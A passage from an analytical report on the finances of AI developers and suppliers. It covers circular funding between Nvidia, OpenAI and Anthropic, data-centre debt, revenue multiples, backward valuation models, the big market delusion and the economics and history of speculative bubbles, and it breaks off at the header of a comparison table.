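The study by Frost and colleagues covers investment, and no company publishes the share of AI revenue that comes from outside these arrangements. A rough estimate is possible from Nvidia's accounts. In the six months to July, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its sales. Even if all of that money had come back as orders, other money would have paid for about three quarters of what Nvidia sold. Fortune (2026) reported that Kress expects AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, which would leave a similar share for other customers.

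But the other three quarters also depend partly on the developers. The largest cloud companies and similar big buyers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre products that Nvidia sold in the three months to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They can pay from their own profits, but they buy many of these chips to serve developers, as Microsoft does for OpenAI.

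Tunguz saw a bad sign in the quarter to July, when sales to these large buyers grew by 13% and sales to everyone else, including most of the companies that need Nvidia's help to buy, grew by 25%. In the next quarter, sales to the large buyers grew faster, by 23% against 18%. Baker predicts that demand for Nvidia's chips will fall sharply if its next chief executive is less willing to finance customers. If he is right, much more than a quarter of Nvidia's sales depend on its support, since guarantees can bring in several dollars of borrowing for each dollar Nvidia expects to pay.

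Anthropic's accounts provide clearer evidence on the developers' side. Its five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so even if all five were also its suppliers, about three quarters would come from other customers. Its operations also generated cash in the first half of 2026, so customers rather than shareholders covered its running costs, including computing.

OpenAI spends more cash than it takes in, so investors pay part of its computing bills, and its suppliers are among the largest of those investors. This makes the charge of circular funding much stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. Both companies also sell to start-ups that pay with venture capital, so some of their revenue from customers other than their suppliers still depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI.

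### Debt raised by data-centre builders

Much of the computing power that developers have promised to buy has not been built yet. The companies building it often borrow the money, and a signed contract with a developer helps persuade lenders that they will be repaid. Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year, about half of it as debt, and sold $25 billion of bonds that month. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, arranged an $8.5 billion loan in March.

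Borrowing has since become expensive for some builders. Francis noted that by November Oracle was paying up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion. Nvidia had paid about 5.6% in June on 30-year notes. On $10 billion, that difference adds about $300 million a year in interest. It partly reflects when each company borrowed and for how long, but lenders also have more trust in Nvidia's finances.

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee lets lenders to SB Energy rely partly on Nvidia's credit instead of OpenAI's, which should make the project cheaper to finance. In August 2026 Nvidia also signed preliminary agreements with large investors, including Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, with the aim of raising more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. For some projects, Nvidia may guarantee part of the equipment's value at the end of its first use. The agreements do not commit anyone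 to lend, so the $500 billion is a target, not existing debt.

The debt is hard to count in full because much of the lending is private and builders often borrow through separate companies set up for a single site. Oracle's borrowing also funds more than its work for OpenAI. The three loans and bond sales by Oracle and CoreWeave total $43.5 billion, a small part of what builders have borrowed.

### Terms that stay secret

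Announcements often omit the price of the chips or computing. Anthropic (2026) described its agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom in gigawatts and gave no sum of money. This matters because a supplier can overpay for a customer's shares and recover the difference by overcharging for its products. Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, and the customer pays $10 billion for chips that others get for $8 billion. Neither side has lost anything, but the supplier's sales to that customer and the customer's valuation are both a quarter too high.

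Independent investors who pay the same price per share are one check on this. The check was weak in OpenAI's March round, because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank put in nearly all the money. Outsiders have even less information about chip prices, because large buyers negotiate them privately.

The conditions of a deal can matter as much as its price. Amazon will invest up to $20 billion more in Anthropic if Anthropic reaches certain milestones, and a milestone that rewards buying more from Amazon would be very different from one that rewards higher sales to customers. Pressure from a supplier may not appear in any contract. Years after Winstar collapsed, a US bankruptcy court found that Lucent had pushed the company to buy unneeded equipment to raise Lucent's own sales, and ordered Lucent to repay $188 million plus interest.

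## Valuation models of how much revenue the prices require

Investors who buy shares in an AI developer at these prices are paying mostly for future sales. Revenue multiples compare the price with current sales, but estimating how much revenue the company must eventually earn to justify that price requires working backwards from it.

### Revenue multiples since 2024

The table compares each company's valuation with its run-rate revenue at the time. OpenAI's run-rates for 2024 and 2025 and Anthropic's for early 2024 come from press reports. OpenAI's run-rate for early 2026 comes from INDmoney's *Anthropic IPO Watch*.

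| Company and date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $157 billion | about $3.6 billion | 44 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $300 billion | $5.5 billion to $10 billion | 30 to 55 |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 (staff sale) | $500 billion | about $13 billion | 38 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | about $25 billion | 34 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about $50 billion | 25 |
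| Anthropic, early 2024 | $18.4 billion | about $0.1 billion | about 180 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $61.5 billion | about $1.4 billion | 44 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | about $81 billion | 19 |

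Revenue grew faster than valuation at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's run-rate rose about 14-fold between October 2024 and November 2026, while its valuation rose eightfold. Since March 2025, Anthropic's run-rate has risen 58-fold and its valuation 24-fold. In the winter of 2024 to 2025, however, OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled in five months, and its revenue may not have kept up.

A falling multiple doesn't prove that a price is reasonable. Investors who paid 180 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue in early 2024 were betting on growth that has since happened, while those who paid 19 times in November 2026 need growth from a base about 800 times larger.

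OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue excludes its partners' share of sales, while Anthropic's $81 billion is gross. OpenAI's gross revenue is about $70 billion, which lowers its multiple from 25 to 18, almost the same as Anthropic's. OpenAI's price is also less settled. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company had extended the round, so it had not yet found buyers for all the shares it wanted to sell at a $1.25 trillion valuation.

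In June PitchBook scored the quality of the two companies' businesses, giving Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. Their valuations worked out to $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and PitchBook concluded that one of the two was mispriced. That doesn't follow, because a company's value need not be proportional to its score.

### Listed companies now and in 1999

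Anthropic looks cheap relative to its revenue next to some listed technology companies. It took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and should add at least $20 billion in the last three, so its IPO price is about 28 times the year's sales. Reuters reported in August 2026, in an article carried by Euronext, that the data-analysis company Palantir was valued at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet services company Cloudflare at 41.6 times.

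In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, Tunguz made a similar comparison earlier in the year using revenue expected over the next twelve months. He put Anthropic at 17 times that revenue, Cloudflare at 23 and Palantir at 49, although he expected Anthropic to grow by 165% and Palantir by 62%. He attributed the discount partly to Anthropic's need for capital and doubts about its eventual profit. Software companies often keep 70 to 80 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run their service, whereas computing alone took 48 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter. But Palantir's multiple may be too high, so a lower multiple than Palantir's is weak evidence that a price is fair.

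Ritter's tables allow a rough comparison with earlier technology IPOs. The median market value divided by median annual sales, after undoing his inflation adjustment, was about 5 in 1997, 40 in 1999, 6 in 2004, 15 in 2021 and 32 in 2025. Ritter uses actual sales over the previous twelve months, which for Anthropic were about $35 billion. On that basis, its IPO multiple was about 42, close to the 1999 figure.

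Anthropic was growing much faster than the typical company that listed in 1999, which supports a higher multiple. But the median 1999 company had sales of about $12 million and could have grown 40-fold while remaining fairly small. A 40-fold increase would take Anthropic's sales to $1.4 trillion, more than any company has ever made in a year. R&D World compares some very large listings and reports that SpaceX listed in June at 94.8 times revenue, compared with 19.8 for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba and 4.8 for the oil company Saudi Aramco.

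Bankers pricing Anthropic's IPO used revenue two years ahead, which is further than usual. According to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026), the company projected sales of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. The IPO price values the company at about 8 times that figure. The multiple looks modest only because the forecast already includes most of the growth a buyer is paying for.

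### Working backwards from the IPO price

On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its IPO at $83 a share. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the resulting valuation at $1.5 trillion. Shares sold for $589 in May, so the company must have since split each one into about ten.

The $1.5 trillion is roughly the company's value on a fully diluted count, which includes shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. Singh noted in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* that the earlier price range gave two valuations. The lower one appears to count only existing shares, as the forecasting service FutureSearch did when it estimated $1.08 trillion to $1.15 trillion. The fully diluted count is more useful to a buyer because most of the extra shares will probably be issued soon.

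Suppose a buyer at $1.5 trillion wants to earn 12% a year for five years.

1. A return of 12% a year multiplies the investment by 1.76 over five years, so Anthropic must be worth $2.64 trillion in late 2031.
2. If investors then pay 25 times a year's profit, it needs a profit of $106 billion.
3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit after tax, it needs revenue of $423 billion.
4. Second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion is equivalent to $46.4 billion a year. Reaching $423 billion from there takes growth of 56% a year.

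The result depends a good deal on the profit margin and the starting revenue. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized, and the run-rate at the end of October was higher.

| Profit margin | Revenue needed | Yearly growth from Q2 ($46.4 billion) | Yearly growth from Q3 ($68 billion) | Yearly growth from October run-rate ($81 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.06 trillion | 87% | 73% | 67% |
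| 25% | $423 billion | 56% | 44% | 39% |
| 40% | $264 billion | 42% | 31% | 27% |

One more quarter of results cut the required growth by 11 to 14 percentage points, which is a reason not to trust any single version of this calculation too much. Growing by 44% a year for five years would be difficult, even though Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The obvious precedent is Nvidia, whose sales rose from $60.9 billion in the financial year to January 2024 to an annual pace of about $463 billion by October 2026. But Nvidia grew by selling chips to the AI industry, and AI developers have to find enough customers of their own to pay for those chips.

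The required revenue also depends on the multiple of profit at which the company is valued in 2031. Dubach (2026), in *Buying the Haystack Might Not Work This Year*, reported that listed technology companies were selling for 30 to 35 times profit. At a 25% margin, Anthropic would need revenue of $302 billion if valued at 35 times profit and $705 billion at 15 times. The 12% is an average over good and bad outcomes, so if there is a one in four chance that the shares become worthless, the company must be worth a third more in the other cases. This raises the required revenue from $423 billion to $564 billion.

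Issuing new shares would raise the required revenue further, because the buyer's return depends on the price of each share, while the calculation uses the value of the whole company. If Anthropic increased its number of shares by 3% a year to pay staff or raise money, it would have to be worth $3.06 trillion in 2031 for the buyer to earn 12%. At a 25% margin, it would then need revenue of $490 billion, or growth of 48% a year from the third-quarter pace. Shares sold for cash reduce the buyer's return less than shares given to staff, because the company can invest the cash.

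The IPO added 956 million new shares, about 5% of the company, which the $1.5 trillion should already include. The banks that sold the shares had the right to buy up to 147 million more.

### Published models and their assumptions

Damodaran's August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), make the same kind of calculation over a longer period. He took a price of $2 trillion, the rumoured IPO target at the time, and assumed a 10% yearly return and a 30% after-tax profit margin. Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matured in ten years and about $2 trillion if it took fifteen.

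Chan Ahn, quoted by Webull, estimated that the same $2 trillion price and 10% return would require $725 billion in revenue by 2036. He assumed a lower margin than Damodaran, which alone would raise the required revenue. His figure is lower because he assumed investors would pay 25 times profits in 2036, while Damodaran's figures imply about 14. If profits grow by 3% a year forever and investors want a 10% return, a company is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), or about 14 times its next year's profit. Paying 25 times makes sense only if investors expect profits to grow much faster than the economy for years after 2036, or if they accept a lower return.

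Damodaran valued Anthropic directly after it filed its prospectus. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, read the filing for growth, profitability, reinvestment and risk. He attributed the slower growth of the third quarter partly to OpenAI's gains in market share and partly to Anthropic's shortage of computing power. Zhitong Finance (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reported that he arrived at a value of $1.48 trillion using these assumptions:

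- revenue of nearly $1 trillion by 2036, or growth of about 31% a year from the third-quarter pace;
- an operating margin of 27.5%, before tax;
- $3 of additional yearly sales for each dollar invested;
- a required return of 9.74% a year.

His estimate is very close to the IPO price, but that is weaker support for the price than it seems, because he thought 2036 revenue could be anywhere from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. At the low end, the company would be worth a small fraction of $1.48 trillion. He also considered the prospectus a weak basis for forecasting so far ahead.

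The research firm New Constructs is far more negative. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, reported its view that a $2 trillion price would require twice Nvidia's profits by 2035, and that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last full financial year, according to Gerut (2026), so twice that profit is about $240 billion. Nvidia has since been earning at about that rate, which makes the target look less absurd than New Constructs intended, though few companies have ever earned so much. The $144 billion is less than Anthropic's cash and available credit at the end of September, so a valuation that low implies that the business will lose money for a long time or that its commitments will cost more than they bring in.

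Coatue, which helped lead Anthropic's February round, made a favourable estimate and stood to gain if others believed it. Newcomer (2026), in *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*, published slides that Coatue had shown to prospective investors in January. In them, Coatue forecast revenue of $18 billion in 2026 and a loss of $14 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. Anthropic passed $18 billion in revenue during the summer, and its operating loss for the first nine months was only about $1.3 billion. Coatue had therefore been too cautious about 2026, despite its incentive to be optimistic. This does not test its forecast for 2030, since one year's sales are a poor guide to prices and competition four years later.

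Dubach compared opposite readings of the market that Andreessen Horowitz and the investment firm AQR published in January 2026. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helped lead OpenAI's March round, stressed demand, citing yearly revenue of $40.6 billion at the 50 largest private AI companies. It also noted that AI chips were in use 80% of the time, compared with only 7% of the fibre-optic cable laid in the dot-com boom. It attributed the rise in share prices to higher profits, since investors were paying 30 to 35 times profit for technology companies, less than half of what they paid in 2000.

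AQR started from the share prices of large American companies in general, which were higher relative to ten years of inflation-adjusted profits than in 96% of the period since 1980. It therefore expected returns of only 3.9% a year above inflation over the next five to ten years, and it estimated a 50% chance that its forecasts would be off by more than three percentage points a year. AQR sells strategies that do well when investors move money out of American technology shares, so it also had a commercial interest in its conclusion.

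Both firms could be right. Chips can be heavily used and AI revenue can grow fast while shareholders earn little, if the price they paid already reflected that growth. High chip use also doesn't show that customers pay enough to cover the chips' cost. AQR's numbers cover an index of large listed companies, so they don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI is worth its price.

In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, rejects such models, arguing that nobody can forecast the distant cash flows of a company whose main product didn't exist in its current form a few years ago. He suggests that the models' answers depend on whether they assume profits will grow forever at 3% or 3.5%. That is an exaggeration, since at a 10% required return the half point changes the final value by about 8%. His larger objection is sound, because Damodaran's best and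 worst revenue figures differ by a factor of seven and a half. Working backwards from the price avoids some of this problem, because it shows what buyers have to believe to justify the price without predicting what will happen.

### What the models disagree about

Each extra year of waiting raises the required revenue by the yearly return investors want, which is why Damodaran's figure rises so steeply between ten and fifteen years. At a 25% margin, a company growing steadily towards $423 billion in sales would reach about $135 billion in 2028. Anthropic projects faster early growth, with sales of $190 billion to $200 billion that year. If it meets that forecast, growth of about 26% a year would be enough from then on.

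How soon growth will slow is uncertain because the record is short. Cape Fear Advisors calculated what a buyer at $2 trillion would earn over ten years if Anthropic, after its next year, grew as fast as Google's parent Alphabet did in its best decade. If next year's revenue was $82 billion, the buyer would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than on US government bonds. If it was $193 billion, the buyer would earn 11.4% to 13.9% a year. At the actual IPO price, these returns would be about three percentage points higher. The low case has become less likely, since the run-rate had reached $81 billion by the end of October. But R&D World notes that some of the demand in early 2026 came from companies that encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, and that Uber and Microsoft later capped their use.

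Price competition could do more damage than slower growth. If Anthropic reaches $423 billion in revenue with a 25% margin after tax and then has to cut its prices by 10% without selling more, its profit drops from $106 billion to about $72 billion. The most direct pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In mid-2026, a million input tokens (fragments of words) and a million output tokens together cost $5.22 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and $35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (DSHR's Blog, 2026).

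Many customers clearly pay for quality, since Anthropic grew very quickly while cheaper models were available. But Damodaran thinks its third quarter was slower partly because some companies switched to cheaper open models. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* also predicts a price war with the large cloud companies, which can subsidise AI from their other profits. Damodaran's August slides suggest that the market may split, with the lowest-cost companies winning in basic AI tools and the makers of the best models still able to charge high prices for difficult work. A margin of 25% or 30% assumes that Anthropic remains one of the makers of the best models and that the market for difficult work is large enough.

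Whether such a margin is possible depends on computing costs. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing and about 43% on everything else, including salaries and marketing, which left a margin of 8% before tax. A 25% margin after tax requires about 32% before tax. If computing stays at 48% of revenue, all other costs must fall to about 20%. The more optimistic models assume that revenue will grow much faster than these other costs, as it did in the first half of 2026. In the third quarter, expensive short-term computing contracts pushed the company back into a loss.

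### The big market delusion

Fortune (2026) reported that before its IPO Anthropic planned to tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's yearly output. A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer. Damodaran's forecast of $1 trillion sounds cautious because it is only about 3% of Anthropic's figure, but any competitor can make the same comparison. Bankers estimated xAI's market at $22 trillion, which Damodaran called "more hallucination than estimate".

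*The Big Market Delusion* (Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran, 2020) describes how a large new market attracts many companies, each with founders and investors who are confident that it will win a good share. Each plan can be reasonable by itself, because some company probably will. But if a market will be worth $1 trillion a year and investors price each of five companies as if it will win 40%, together they are counting on $2 trillion. Investors miss this because each one studies a single company and treats its rivals as a risk to it, without considering that the rivals' investors have made the same assumption.

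"The Big Market Delusion" uses online advertising in 2015 as one of its cases. Damodaran estimated how much revenue each listed company needed to justify its share price, and the total was more than he thought the whole market could provide. The market did become very large, and in 2024 Google's parent Alphabet and Facebook's owner Meta together took in about $425 billion from advertising. But Yahoo, another company in the group, sold its main business to Verizon for about $4.5 billion in 2017. A group of companies can therefore be overpriced as a whole even if shares in the largest winners turn out to have been cheap.

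By the same calculation, OpenAI would need revenue of about $350 billion in 2031 to justify its price of $1.25 trillion, assuming a 12% annual return, a valuation of 25 times profit and a 25% profit margin. With Anthropic's $423 billion, the two companies would need about $775 billion. According to Dubach, the largest cloud companies need AI revenue of about $1 trillion a year by 2030 to earn 10% on their data centre spending. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to win most of a market that size, in competition with Google, Meta, xAI and the makers of open-weight models.

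Damodaran's version covers the whole industry. He put the combined price of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he called probably conservative. At an average margin of 20%, they would need about $5 trillion in annual revenue within ten years to justify that price, or more than $8 trillion if it took fifteen. The research firm Gartner estimates that the world spent about $5.4 trillion on all information technology in 2025. AI companies hope to take revenue from wage budgets as well as technology budgets, so the total isn't impossible, but it requires AI to replace or add to a great deal of human work at a good price.

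Prices are averages over many possible outcomes, so investors can pay a high price for each of several rivals without believing that all of them will win. If five companies each have a one in five chance of taking an entire $1 trillion market, each should be priced as if it will earn $200 billion, and the five figures add up to the size of the market. Working backwards from a price gives this average, so the revenues that rivals' prices require can be added together. The total shows that some prices are too high only if it exceeds the likely size of the whole market, and even then it doesn't show which ones.

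AI companies also buy from one another, so the revenue requirement is somewhat easier to meet than it looks. If a customer pays $100 for a coding tool and its maker pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, the two companies report $160 of revenue from $100 of spending. The industry could therefore meet a $5 trillion requirement with less than $5 trillion from outside customers. Profits aren't counted twice in this way, so at a 20% margin the industry still needs about $1 trillion a year in profit.

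## Theory and history of speculative bubbles

The revenue calculations assume that people buy shares for a company's future profits, but some buyers may care more about reselling. Some economic theories explain how resale can push prices above anyone's estimate of those profits, and others explain how very high prices can be reasonable. Each theory predicts signs that outsiders can look for, such as heavy trading or rising debt.

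### When doubters cannot bet against a share

Doidge and colleagues argue that optimists have more influence on the price of a private company because sceptics can't easily sell its shares short. This argument goes back to the economist Edward Miller, who made the general case in 1977.

Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, put Miller's argument into a small model. Investors' estimates of a share's value are spread evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ, so μ is the average estimate and κ measures how much investors disagree. A is the discount they want for bearing the risk of owning the company. With short selling, the price is μ − A. Without short selling, the price is μ + κ − 2√(κA) if κ is larger than A.

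Suppose the average estimate is $100 and the discount is $10.

| Range of estimates | Price with short selling | Price without short selling |
|---|---|---|
| $90 to $110 | $90 | $90 |
| $50 to $150 | $90 | $105 |
| $20 to $180 | $90 | $123 |

The average opinion is the same in every row, but when doubters can't sell short, more disagreement leads to a higher price.

Private AI shares fit this model well. Investors disagree widely about what AI developers will earn, short selling is nearly impossible, and a sceptical fund that declines to join a round does not directly affect the price. Sceptics can still bet against listed companies that depend on the developers, such as CoreWeave and Oracle. Developers also sell many new shares, and each sale has to reach less optimistic buyers. In the middle row, doubling the number of shares doubles the discount to $20 and lowers the price from $105 to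 $87.

Resale can raise the price further. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth $50. They know that next year's news will lead one group to value it at $70 and the other at $30, and each group thinks it has an even chance of being the one at $70. A buyer who had to keep the share forever would pay $50. But one group will value the share at $70 next year whatever the news is, so a buyer who can resell it would pay $70 today, ignoring interest, and the extra $20 is the value of being able to resell.

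Michael Harrison and David Kreps described this effect in 1978. In *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, Scheinkman and Xiong (2003) attributed the disagreement to overconfidence, with each group of investors trusting its own information too much. Their model predicts heavy trading, because shares change hands whenever one group becomes more optimistic than the other. In the late 1990s, internet companies made up 6% of the US stock market's value but 20% of its trading.

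This sign is hard to look for in private AI companies because they restrict resales. Anthropic's shares might trade far more if the company allowed it. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, by Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, presents a related model in which a bubble is larger when few shares are available to trade, and the price drops when insiders' lock-ups end. Anthropic's IPO sold only about 5% of the company, so its early market price could also reflect mainly the optimists' views.

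### When uncertainty justifies a high price

Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi (2004) argue in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* that high share prices can be reasonable when nobody knows how fast a company will grow. The usual formula for steady growth values a share at its next dividend divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. If investors require 20% a year and know the growth rate, a price of 50 times the next dividend implies growth of 18%. If growth could be anywhere in a range about 14 percentage points wide, an average of 13.06% justifies the same price, because fast growth adds more to the value than slow growth takes away.

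In this example, about 60% of the share's value comes from the 7% of cases in which dividends grow by more than 19% a year forever, which no company can do. Pastor and Veronesi therefore built a fuller model in which competition eventually ends a company's unusual profits. They calculated how uncertain investors must have been for Nasdaq prices to be fair on 10 March 2000, when the index peaked at 5,048.62. That much uncertainty would make share prices swing about as much as they actually did, so Pastor and Veronesi concluded that the prices could have been reasonable.

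By October 2002 the Nasdaq had fallen 78% from its peak, to 1,114. In Pastor and Veronesi's model, such a fall could happen without a bubble if investors learned that growth would be slower than they had hoped, although most people take the fall as proof of one.

The theory also predicts that price ratios will fall as the technology's importance becomes clearer, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025). The fall in Anthropic's revenue multiple fits this prediction, but such a fall would be normal for any fast-growing company.

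Pastor and Veronesi (2009) proposed another mechanism. When few companies use a new technology, investors can spread the risk that it fails by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they want a higher return and pay less for shares. *The AI boom* (2026), by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues at the European Central Bank, uses this argument to conclude that share prices are likely to fall whether or not today's prices are rational.

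Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute the 2009 mechanism. They found that the main version of the model produces a boom and bust only if companies must decide on a fixed date whether to adopt the technology. When companies can adopt it at any time, the pattern does not arise naturally. They also found no sign of the mechanism in dot-com share prices. Their criticism does not affect the simpler argument about uncertain growth, but it weakens the claim that even rational prices should be expected to fall.

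The AI sell-off of late 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the theories apart. By early November, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres, the Nasdaq had fallen at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). On 25 November the Nasdaq 100 lost more than 4% (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). Limits on data centres would reduce AI companies' future profits, so rational investors would pay less for the shares. But speculators betting on rising prices would also sell after such news.

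### Credit booms

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger and the economist Hyman Minsky emphasized the role of borrowing. In Kindleberger's account, a boom starts when something new, such as an invention, creates real opportunities for profit. Lenders expand credit, prices rise, and people who know little about the business join in. Eventually some insiders sell, lenders become cautious, and borrowers have to sell at the same time.

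Minsky sorted borrowers by how they expect to repay. The safest can cover both interest and the original loan from their income. Others can pay only the interest and must replace old loans with new ones. The riskiest can't pay even the interest and depend on rising asset prices, an arrangement Minsky called Ponzi finance. He argued that long periods of prosperity move an economy towards riskier borrowing, because lenders who have suffered no losses relax their terms.

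The theory therefore predicts growing debt and weaker borrowers. The developers' rounds, however, were mostly sales of shares. A developer whose costs exceed its income still resembles Minsky's riskiest borrowers, because it needs new investment to pay its bills. If investors lose confidence, shareholders bear the loss first, but data-centre builders that have borrowed against the developer's contracts may also be unable to repay their lenders.

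### How often a sharp price rise ends in a crash

Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate, doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense, because nobody has shown that anyone can predict when prices will fall. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) tested his claim on the share returns of 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within the next two years.

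They found 40 such price rises, of which 21 ended in a crash. They then tried other thresholds and repeated the test on industries abroad, where they found 107 price rises in 31 countries.

| Rise over two years, in total and above the market | Crashed within two years, US | Crashed within two years, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

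An American industry had a 14% chance of crashing in any two-year period, so a doubling in its share price made a crash nearly four times as likely. But Fama was largely right about average returns. After the 40 rises, the industries' shares gained an average of 7% over one year and nothing over two, about the same as the wider market.

Even an investor who correctly predicts a crash can lose money by betting on it too early. After doubling, prices in the 21 industries that crashed rose another 30% on average before peaking about half a year later. German internet shares kept rising for 23 months. American health companies doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years.

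Greenwood and colleagues also looked for features that separated the rises that crashed from those that didn't. The ones that crashed more often had:

- share prices that had become more volatile over the previous year;
- more companies selling new shares;
- larger gains among younger companies than older ones;
- a price rise that came mostly in the second year;
- high prices in the stock market as a whole.

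Heavy trading, the sign that Scheinkman and Xiong's theory predicts, didn't help identify the American crashes because it was common both in industries that crashed and in those that didn't. Sales growth didn't help either, because industries whose shares doubled generally had fast-growing sales, including those that crashed. That weakens the most common defence of AI prices, which is that revenue has grown even faster than prices.

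AI has at least two of the warning signs. Companies have begun selling more shares, and the youngest companies have gained most. Anthropic's price rose 24-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while AI-related shares as a group rose by roughly a quarter between October 2025 and July 2026. The study's odds describe whole industries of listed companies, so they can't be applied directly to Anthropic.

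The American sample also has fewer than 40 independent cases, because four of the rises belonged to the dot-com boom and others to the boom of the 1920s. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven features, so some could have seemed to matter by chance, and only a few still did after a strict correction for this. Similar results in other countries are better support, although many of those rises coincided with American ones.

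Sarkar and Wells (2026) tried to date bubbles from prices alone. Share prices normally behave roughly like a random walk, in which the next price is the last one plus an unpredictable change. They tested for periods when prices instead grew explosively, with each rise leading to a larger one, and allowed for changes in volatility over time. Most of the large AI-related companies they tested had such a period. The evidence was strongest for Google's parent Alphabet and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and they dated Nvidia's episode from January to August 2024.

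Nvidia's price went on to reach about $147 in November 2024, up from $18 at the start of 2023, so the end of its "bubble" wasn't a crash. The test uses only prices, so it can't show whether profits are also growing explosively, as Nvidia's were. It also needs frequent prices, which private companies don't have. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that signs of a bubble should be stronger in the valuations of private AI companies than in those of profitable suppliers. The paper proposes a way to test this but contains no results.

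### Earlier investment booms

In the British railway boom of the 1840s, share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845 and had lost about two thirds of their peak value by 1850. Spending on railway building peaked in 1847, two years after share prices, at about 7% of Britain's national income. Investors had bought many of their shares by paying a small deposit, and the companies could later require them to pay the rest. This is partly why building continued while share prices fell.

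AI spending is smaller than that but larger than spending during the internet boom. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and similar companies are on course to spend more than $750 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, over 2% of US GDP. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), citing Goldman Sachs, put all technology investment at nearly 5% of GDP, above its dot-com peak.

US venture deals came to about 1% of GDP in both 2000 and 2025, and about 2% in the first nine months of 2026. The Financial Times, as summarised by the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, counted $10.5 billion of venture money for internet start-ups in 2000 and more than $200 billion a year for AI in 2025. That comparison is misleading because the 2000 figure must use a narrow definition, as all US venture deals that year totaled about $105 billion.

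Today's leading AI suppliers are much more profitable than the leading suppliers of 2000. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was worth more than $500 billion in March 2000, about 200 times its yearly profit. Nvidia was worth $4.49 trillion in March 2026, about 37 times its profit in the year to January. The comparison is less favourable for AI developers, since OpenAI loses more money than any dot-com start-up did.

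Telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay fibre-optic cable, and the phone company WorldCom had about $41 billion of debt when it went bankrupt in 2002. Large cloud companies long paid for AI from their own profits, but this is changing. Bernstein and Cummings cited forecasts that the free cash flow (cash left after investment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined could drop from an average of $45 billion a quarter since the pandemic to about $4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI-related companies had sold about $335 billion of debt by mid-2026, more than twice the 2025 level.

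Far fewer technology companies are going public than during the dot-com bubble. Ritter counted 370 technology IPOs in 1999 and 34 in 2025. Bernstein and Cummings found that there were about half as many IPOs of all kinds in the latest five years as in 1995 to 2000, but that they were about twice as large on average, so their total size was similar. Small companies without a working business have less chance to list and then collapse, but a few very large listings concentrate the risk in companies that many index funds will own.

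| | British railways, 1840s | Internet and telecoms, about 2000 | AI, 2026 |
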